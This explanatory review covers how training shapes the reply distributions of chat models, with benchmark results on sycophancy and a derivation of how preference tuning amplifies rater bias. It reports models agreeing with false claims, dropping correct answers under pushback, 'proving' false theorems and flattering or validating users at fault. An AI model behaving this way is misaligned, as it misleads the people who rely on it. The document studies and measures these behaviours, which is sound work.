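# Sycophancy and uniformity in the replies of language models, and how to measure the tails of their response distributions

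## How a chat model comes to have a distribution of replies

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with users, praise their work or spare their feelings more than the facts or the merits warrant. Uniformity is a tendency to give much the same reply every time. Researchers have found both in chat assistants, and both come at least partly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both are changes in the model's reply distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The user sees one draw from that distribution.

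A user can learn little about the distribution from a single reply. Someone who asks for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and gets a botanist called Elara, has no reason to find the name odd without asking again. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected many replies to this request, and most of the characters were named Elara. They add that "Elara Voss", a name many models often produce, did not appear in public records or published text before 2023, which rules out a famous person or character as the source.

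### Sampling one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn. Since an early draw alters all the later probabilities, a different word near the start can lead to a very different reply.

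Whoever runs the model can reshape the probabilities before each draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the two most common settings, temperature and top-p sampling. Temperature is a number t by which the software divides the model's raw token scores before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. Values below 1 shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales what remains.

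Take an invented case in which a model has written "Your essay is" and only four words can follow.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 60% | 83% | 43% | 62.5% |
| good | 25% | 14% | 28% | 26% |
| fine | 11% | 3% | 18% | 11.5% |
| weak | 4% | 0.4% | 11% | 0% |

Halving the temperature makes the critical word about ten times rarer. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes it, because the other three words cover 96% of the probability.

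Sampling from a model's full distribution can produce incoherent text, which is a good reason to cut the tail. Holtzman and colleagues found this with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, and blamed the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens that together carry too much probability. Searching for the most probable text instead produced bland repetition. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives a repeatable output. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that this output may not be typical of what the model gives when sampled.

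A reply distribution therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of one model by drawing 16 replies per prompt from each at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. It uses these values even for the version whose recommended temperature is 1.0, so that differences in settings can't be mistaken for differences in training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), however, reports that some models collapse to a single output whatever the temperature or top-p.

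### The training stages

The probabilities come from training, which for most chat models has several stages. Companies seldom publish the details, so the clearest examples come from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full sequence of these stages.

A chat model begins as a base model, which learns only to predict text. Olmo 3's base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, and finally a portion of long documents. The selected material included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages of training. So a recent base model has seen some assistant-style text before anyone trains it to act as an assistant.

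Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with written replies and train the model to imitate the replies. The earlier recipe, published in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), used 939,344 prompts at this stage, and language models had written many of the replies.

Preference tuning uses comparisons. Somebody looks at two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons first go into a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the vote. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

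exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter: adding ten points to every reply to a prompt would change nothing. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

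What is called human feedback often comes at least partly from language models. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues drew replies from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the reply with the highest average rating as the preferred one and paired it with a rejected reply chosen at random from the lower-rated ones.

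Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A program replaces the reward model and tests, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether the reply has exactly three paragraphs. The model receives a fixed reward if its reply passes. Flattery does not affect the result, but the program cannot test whether a poem is good, so developers still rely on someone's judgement for such questions.

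### What reward does to the probabilities

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a model were trained only to maximise reward, the optimal model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is calculated by drawing replies from the tuned model, finding how many times more probable each has become than it was at the start, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when nothing has changed. The penalty for abandoning an uncommon kind of reply is small. A model that dropped one tenth of its replies entirely and made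 the others proportionally more probable would have a divergence of only about 0.1, while a model that kept only that tenth would reach 2.3.

With x for the prompt, y for the reply, π for the tuned distribution and π₀ for the starting one, training aims to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over replies from the tuned model. In words: get as much reward as possible, less a charge for distance. β is the tilt strength. A large β makes distance cheap, so reward dominates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the letter this way, and so does everything below. Rafailov, Korbak, Lambert and their colleagues write β for the multiplier on the KL term instead, which is one over the tilt strength. In their papers a large β means a *weaker* push towards reward, and a reader who moves between the two conventions can easily get a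 result backwards.

This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one reply to another can bring no gain. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero, while holding the sum of the probabilities at one, gives

log π(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + β × r(x, y) + a constant,

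and taking exponentials gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)).

The tuned probability of a reply is proportional to its starting probability, π₀, times exp(β × reward). In practice, π₀ is usually the distribution of the model after SFT, though papers often call it the "base" distribution. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

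Suppose two replies are equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 1. Raters prefer the higher-reward reply 73% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model also gives that reply 73% of the pair's combined probability. This share rises to 99.3% at β = 5 and about 99.995% at β = 10, so the model favors the reply much more strongly than raters do.

Under the formula, every reply keeps some probability, because a positive number times an exponential is positive. But that probability can be as small as one in a trillion, and top-p sampling can then cut it to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore seems too generous in presenting this property as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of probability on one or a few kinds of reply.

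Developers can get a similar tilt without training the language model further. In best-of-N selection, they draw N replies, score them with a reward model and show the user the highest-scoring one. If one reply in ten is critical and the reward model always ranks critical replies last, best-of-4 returns a critical reply only when all four are critical, which happens once in 10,000 times.

The formula describes an ideal end point that training algorithms approximate, and some recipes omit some of its terms. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty. In the formula, that corresponds to an infinite β, though a finite training run stops before reaching the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

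### Centre, spread and tails

Text has no natural unit of variation, which makes it hard to say how a distribution of replies has changed. One of the thirteen researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed had seen a model write stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar. The usual solution is to score each reply for one property, such as how much it praises the user. The scores then have a centre (the average score), a spread (how far scores typically lie from the average) and tails (the rare replies with very high or very low scores). The interviewees cared about all three, and considered the outliers disproportionately important for reliability and safety.

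An invented example shows how differently they can move. A user submits an essay, and a judge scores each possible reply for praise from 0 to 100. Before tuning, the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. After tuning, the mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 5. A reply counts as critical if it scores 40 or below, and as extreme praise if it scores 95 or above. In the middle rows of the table, only the mean or only the standard deviation changes.

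| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a critical reply | Chance of extreme praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 15 | about 9% | about 1% |
| Higher mean only | 75 | 15 | about 1% | about 9% |
| Narrower spread only | 60 | 5 | about 3 in 100,000 | about 1 in a trillion |
| After tuning | 75 | 5 | about 1 in a trillion | about 3 in 100,000 |

A higher average and a narrower spread are separate changes. If only the average rose, one user in a hundred would still get a candid reply, and gushing replies would become nine times as common. With both changes, candid criticism practically disappears, and gushing replies also become about 300 times rarer. A tester who counted only gushing replies would report an improvement, and one who looked only at the mean would see a 15-point rise and might think it tolerable.

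The tilt formula also separates the change in mean from the change in spread. If reward rose linearly with praise, tilting this bell curve would move its mean and leave its standard deviation at 15. For the tilted curve to have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, the reward would have to peak at a praise score of about 77 and fall on both sides, penalising replies that were too warm as well as those that were too cold.

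All these figures concern one prompt, but replies also vary because prompts do. Reif and colleagues found that practitioners distinguish the variety among replies to the same input from differences across prompts. Mixing the two gives misleading numbers. Suppose the model's average praise differs from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 12, while replies to any one essay have a standard deviation of 5. The pooled replies then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13. They look varied, even though a writer who asks again about the same essay gets almost the same verdict.

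Real praise scores need not be normally distributed, and on a scale that stops at 100 they cannot be exactly normal. This hardly matters for the averages, but it matters a great deal for the tails. Suppose that after tuning, one reply in 1,000 still came from the old, broader distribution. Rounded to whole numbers, the mean would still be 75 and the standard deviation 5, so nobody could detect the difference from those two figures, but the chance of a critical reply would be about 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in a trillion.

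## What counts as sycophancy and how often models show it

A praise score measures only one of the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy. A model can also agree with a false claim in the user's question, or capitulate by dropping a correct answer because the user objects. It can mirror the user's opinions, for instance by recommending different policies to a conservative and a liberal. It can also protect the user's self-image too much, by validating conduct that other people would criticise or by giving vague advice where a friend would be blunt. Researchers call this last behaviour social sycophancy.

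*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts 70 papers by the behaviour each one studied. Its taxonomy separates replies about the user's position (claims and opinions) from replies about the user as a person (abilities and feelings). It also separates explicit sycophancy, such as open agreement or flattery, from implicit forms, such as selective evidence or a softened tone. The table shows how many papers fall in each cell, and a paper can fall in more than one.

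| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the research concerns models that openly side with a mistaken or opinionated user. Only one paper covers a model that quietly lowers its standards to suit a user's supposed ability.

The same team asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the researchers disagreed about what it is. Switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback got the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21. Explicit and implicit behaviour towards the user's position scored about the same (1.13 and 1.20), but explicit behaviour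 towards the person averaged 1.15 and implicit behaviour only 0.14. Many experts would therefore not call a model sycophantic for leaving out criticism that might hurt the user.

Ye and colleagues put the reliability of the average ratings at 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The figure is high mostly because the average includes many people. For a single expert it was 0.184, so less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. Unfamiliarity with the research can't explain much of the disagreement, since 47 of the respondents had written one of the reviewed papers.

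### Whether the behaviours are separate inside the model

Two behaviours with the same label could share a cause. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared cause in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used simple questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. For each behaviour, they calculated the difference between the average activations for replies that showed it and for replies that did not. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space.

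In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the activation directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement to the activations while the model was writing changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the rate of the most affected other behaviour by 1.0.

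This is good evidence against a single internal mechanism for agreement and flattery, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversation. The team wrote the praise themselves and attached it to right and wrong answers alike, so the two behaviours varied independently in the data used to find the directions. They had no naturalistic test of praise and used only linear methods. Behavioural scores also suggest that sycophancy is not a single trait. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which test side-taking, mirroring and acceptance of delusions, among other things.

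### Tests of agreement and capitulation

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and many later tests resemble the ones it used. To measure agreement with false claims, it posed factual questions with and without a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. The suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

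Sharma and colleagues tested capitulation by having the user question the model's answer. The user expresses doubt and asks, "Are you sure?" The model responds, and the user then requests a final answer. The researchers counted how often a model apologised for a correct answer and, separately, how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These rates can differ a lot because a model may apologise and then repeat its original answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

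Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, applied more pressure. They put questions in mathematics and medicine to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then rebutted the answers. The mildest rebuttal is a plain contradiction, and stronger ones add a claim of expertise, a justification and finally a made-up citation. The user argues against the model's first answer whether it was right or wrong. Fanous and colleagues call a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. (Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, which is a mistake.)

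SycEval's headline sycophancy rate was 58.19%. In 43.52% of all cases the change was progressive, meaning the model moved to a right answer, and in 14.66% it was regressive, meaning it moved to a wrong one. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that a model that corrects a real error gets the same label as one that gives in to pressure. The label has some justification. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied SycEval to models at different stages of training, even the rebuttals that pushed towards the right answer came with fabricated support, so a model that accepted one may have been right for a bad reason. But a model can also recheck its answer after a plain contradiction and find a real mistake, and the headline rate counts both as sycophancy.

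As a measure of capitulation, however, 14.66% is too low, because the denominator includes cases where the model had no correct answer to abandon. The models corrected a wrong answer in 43.52% of cases, so at most 56.48% began with a right one. They therefore abandoned right answers in at least 14.66/56.48, or 26%, of the cases where they could have.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used much harder material to test whether models agree with false claims. GPT-5-mini altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false but plausible statements, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined them, leaving 504. In one example, the original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

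A language model sorted the replies into four classes. An ideal reply disproves the false statement and recovers the true theorem. A reply in the second class recovers the theorem without disproving the false statement, and one in the third notices that the statement is false but doesn't recover the theorem. A sycophantic reply "proves" the false statement. GPT-5's replies were sycophantic least often (29.0%) and DeepSeek-V3.1's most often (70.2%).

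Some of those false proofs surely result from poor mathematical ability. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 47.7% when it had failed to solve the original problem and 21.5% when it had solved it. The second figure is closer to a measure of sycophancy, though the model may still have missed the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had almost equal rates, 43.2% and 42.4%, so inability explains much less of its score.

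### Tests of praise, opinions and social sycophancy

To test feedback, Sharma and colleagues asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They then repeated each request with a line in which the user said they liked or had written the text (the favourable conditions), or disliked or had not written it (the unfavourable ones). GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The score is how often that happened in the favourable condition minus how often it happened in the unfavourable one. All the assistants shifted towards the user's stated preference. The test measures how much a model tailors its feedback to the user, so it can miss general flattery. A model that gave every poem the same high praise would score zero.

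Tests of opinion mirroring have a similar design. In the early tests by Perez and colleagues (2022), which Sharma and colleagues treat as proofs of concept, users stated their view and the researchers checked whether the model's answer agreed with it. Questions of opinion usually have no correct answer, so the evidence has to come from how the model's answers change between users with different views.

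Requests for personal advice have no answer key, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with people's. It gave 3,027 such requests to 11 models and used GPT-4o to label the replies. Models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, against 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, against 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, against 60% for people.

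Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the author was at fault in all of these posts. Across the two datasets, Cheng and colleagues report that models preserved the user's face, meaning their desired self-image, 45 percentage points more than humans did, although their breakdown gives 47 points for the advice questions and 46 for the Reddit posts. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on the Reddit posts. It validated authors about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 points less often.

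A model that defends a blameworthy author might apply different moral standards from Reddit's. To check, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had sided with the author and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other party's point of view. For both versions, the models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

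Clearing both sides of a dispute is inconsistent, but deference to the user is only one explanation. A model that cleared 69% of narrators at random would also clear both in 48% of pairs, because 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48. The model might also rarely condemn anyone, or treat whichever account it is given as true. Some evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who also rewrote the posts in the third person so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. GPT-4o's rate of lenient verdicts fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's went from 67% to 68%. Most of these verdicts evidently did not depend on the user's involvement.

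### What else can raise a score

If the user suggests a wrong answer, that answer appears more often in the prompt than its rivals, and a model may repeat it for that reason alone. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by putting the same answer into an unrelated passage, and the effect of the extra words by adding a similar line that contains no answer. Sharma and colleagues used one prompt that helps separate repetition from deference, in which the user doubts the *correct* answer by name. Repetition should then push the model towards the correct answer, while deference to the user should push it away.

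A model may also be right to adopt a user's answer, because the user may know something. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance and answer B 30%, and a user who is right four times in five says B. Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and B a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so B now has a 63% chance and the model should switch. If the user is right only three times in five, A stays ahead with 61%. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues to count as sycophancy only the part of a shift that exceeds what such a calculation would justify. This is hard to apply because someone has to decide how reliable the user is, and most chats contain little evidence of that.

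A human baseline also has problems. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues compared each model with the top-voted comment, on posts they had selected because readers condemned the author. Few friends would be so blunt. A third dataset, 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions built in, had no human replies, so the team used 50% as the baseline. Models went along with the assumption 86% of the time, which gives a score of 36 points. The score would be 26 points if people accepted these assumptions as often as they accepted the framing of the advice questions, and 86 with a baseline of zero.

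### What a long history does to the rate

Most of these tests use a fresh conversation, while real assistants often have access to old ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not suggest the user was at fault in any way. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from those conversations.

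| Model | Rate with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the five models, a short user profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user.

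They also tried conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with the student. These raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, more than half the increase from the students' own conversations. So a good part of the apparent effect of knowing the user may come from the length of the prompt. The Llama figures need particular caution because the model wrote gibberish after many of the long contexts, and the team had to exclude those cases.

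Opinion mirroring followed a different pattern. The students read explanations of political topics that the model wrote with and without access to their history, and rated on a four-point scale how well each matched their views. Access to the history made no significant difference overall, but it improved the match by about a quarter to half a point where the model had correctly inferred a student's politics. Whether that counts as sycophancy or welcome personalisation depends on what the student wanted.

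### Which rates can be compared

A percentage from one test says little about a percentage from another, because each counts a different event.

| Test | What the rate counts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues | Answers that changed between right and wrong after a rebuttal | 57% (ChatGPT-4o) | 62% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Cheng and colleagues, paired conflicts | Conflicts in which the model cleared both sides | 15% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 68% (Llama 3 8B) |
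| Petrov and colleagues | False theorems that the model "proved" | 29% (GPT-5) | 70% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Jain and colleagues, no history | Replies that suggested no fault in a user at fault | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73% (GPT-4.1 Mini) |

GPT-5's sycophancy rate is 29% on the false theorems and 22% on the paired conflicts, and GPT-5.1's is 41% on the advice requests. These rates come from three different tests, so they don't show a trend.

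Even the ranking of models can change from test to test. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini is the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT, and they attribute this to the different behaviours measured. That is probably part of the reason, but the reversal is less striking because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. SycEval's rates also differ by less than six percentage points across models, and its overall rate counts accepting a correction as sycophancy.

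Comparisons within one test are safer. On ELEPHANT's advice questions, GPT-4o avoided direct guidance 78 percentage points more often than people did, and GPT-5 did so 32 points more often. GPT-5 also told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault about half as often as GPT-4o (22% against 40%). But it was the worst of the 11 models at challenging doubtful assumptions. OpenAI had said that it designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and these results support that claim for some behaviours and contradict it for others.

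All of these rates are also averages over many prompts. Cheng and colleagues drew one reply per prompt, so GPT-4o's 40% could mean that it had a 40% chance of telling both sides they were not at fault in every conflict, or that it always did so in 40% of conflicts and never in the rest.

The newest model in these four studies is a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for models released in 2026. Ye and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published from real use, which put Claude's sycophancy rate at 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the others. These figures are not comparable with benchmark scores, since users chose the topics and many requests give a model little occasion to flatter. They also do not show that pushback doubles the rate, because people may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already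 more sycophantic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say their recent models are less sycophantic than earlier ones. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that these claims still needed independent tests, which should specify which kind of sycophancy had decreased.

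## How training on human approval makes agreement and praise more likely

If raters favour agreeable replies slightly more than the replies deserve, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and preference tuning then makes agreement more common. Researchers have tested these steps separately and found stronger evidence for some than for others.

### What raters favour

Sharma and colleagues began with the votes themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The votes came without reasons, so the team had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to the user's views. A feature φᵢ scored +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then estimated a weight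 αᵢ for each feature:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)).

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out votes correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the features captured nearly everything the larger model could predict. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted votes better. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. All the effects were small, and with everything else equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

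A reply that matches the user's view may be correct, and the regression could allow for this only as well as GPT-4 could judge truthfulness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had a language model label each claim in the user's message as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The team applied it to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between replies from different models, and to Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

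| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable reply, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Part of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which a good assistant should provide. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

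Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which annotators generally prefer agreement and models learn flattery from them. That seems right as a description of the votes, but the effect on a tuned model may not be small, because tuning can exaggerate raters' preferences.

### Persuasive errors and returning users

People who vote on ordinary chats seldom have to choose between a good false reply and a good true one. Sharma and colleagues built such pairs from 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. For each misconception, they had a model make 4,096 attempts at a persuasive paragraph supporting it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared these paragraphs with truthful replies, using the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2.

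The sycophantic paragraph outscored a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me," 95% of the time, but a one-line denial is a poor reply even when it is right. Truthful replies that explained the error usually outscored the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest of eight levels of misconception they scored lower 45% of the time. Difficulty meant the probability Claude 2 gave to the claim being true, so some of those lower scores may reflect gaps in the reward model's knowledge rather than a bias toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

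For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an explained correction and a sycophantic paragraph. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the belief themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. The experiment therefore measures how well non-experts resist a persuasive falsehood, and provides little evidence about how much people like being agreed with.

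*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* led by Cheng and Lee, studied users and reports the effects named in its title. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite it as evidence that sycophancy can reinforce false or harmful beliefs. Dependence also matters for training, because companies look at how much people use a model as well as how they rate it. If flattery brings people back, a company can select for it without asking anyone whether they like it.

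### How rater bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically how a bias among raters affects the reward and then the model. When a user states a false belief, the model's reply can either agree with it or correct it. Only comparisons of mixed pairs, with one reply of each kind, show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction with probability P, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by log(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues average this difference over pairs of one agreeing reply and one correction, weighting replies by how often the starting model gives them, to get a quantity B. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction by exactly B. If raters choose the agreeing reply 62%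 of the time in every such pair, the gap is about 0.5.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose 95% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 57% of its comparisons with corrections. The common agreeing replies each get a reward about 0.41 higher than a correction, but the bad ones get 9.2 less, so the average reward for agreement is about 0.08 lower. Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore give the wrong sign for the difference in average reward.

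Real votes may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and when they don't, even the sign of B can be misleading. A second theorem bounds how far the reward gap can fall below B. If every win probability, actual or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by ε on average, the gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). For example, if win probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, agreement gets a higher reward on average whenever B is above 0.22.

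Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive reply may feel kinder even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and reward the reply that matches it. The second reason should matter most when people rate replies to their own prompts, as a chatbot's users do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent labellers, but they did not test this.

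### How the reward changes the replies

After tuning, under the formula for the ideal end point, each reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and β the tilt strength. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The central result of Shapira and colleagues is that

change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov₀(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

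Cov₀ is the covariance over replies from the starting model, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the same replies. Since Z is positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have above-average values of exp(βr). The change over a set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, so a rise on some prompts can hide a fall on others.

The result is easier to use in terms of two groups. Let p be the starting share of agreeing replies, m₁ the average of exp(βr) among them, and m₀ the same average among corrections. Tuning multiplies the total weight of one group by m₁ and the other by m₀, so

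new share of agreement = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies agree with a false claim, and each of these earns 0.5 more reward than a correction. At β = 2, m₁/m₀ is e¹, or about 2.72, and the share of agreement rises from 30% to 54%. At β = 4, the ratio is e², or about 7.39, and the share reaches 76%, even though raters preferred the agreeing reply only 62% of the time. The table adds two other invented cases.

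| Starting replies | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% agree, and each earns 0.5 more than a correction | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.1% agree, and each earns 0.5 more | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 13% |
| 30% agree; 99 in 100 of these earn 0.5 less and 1 in 100 earns 3 more | 26% | 65% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

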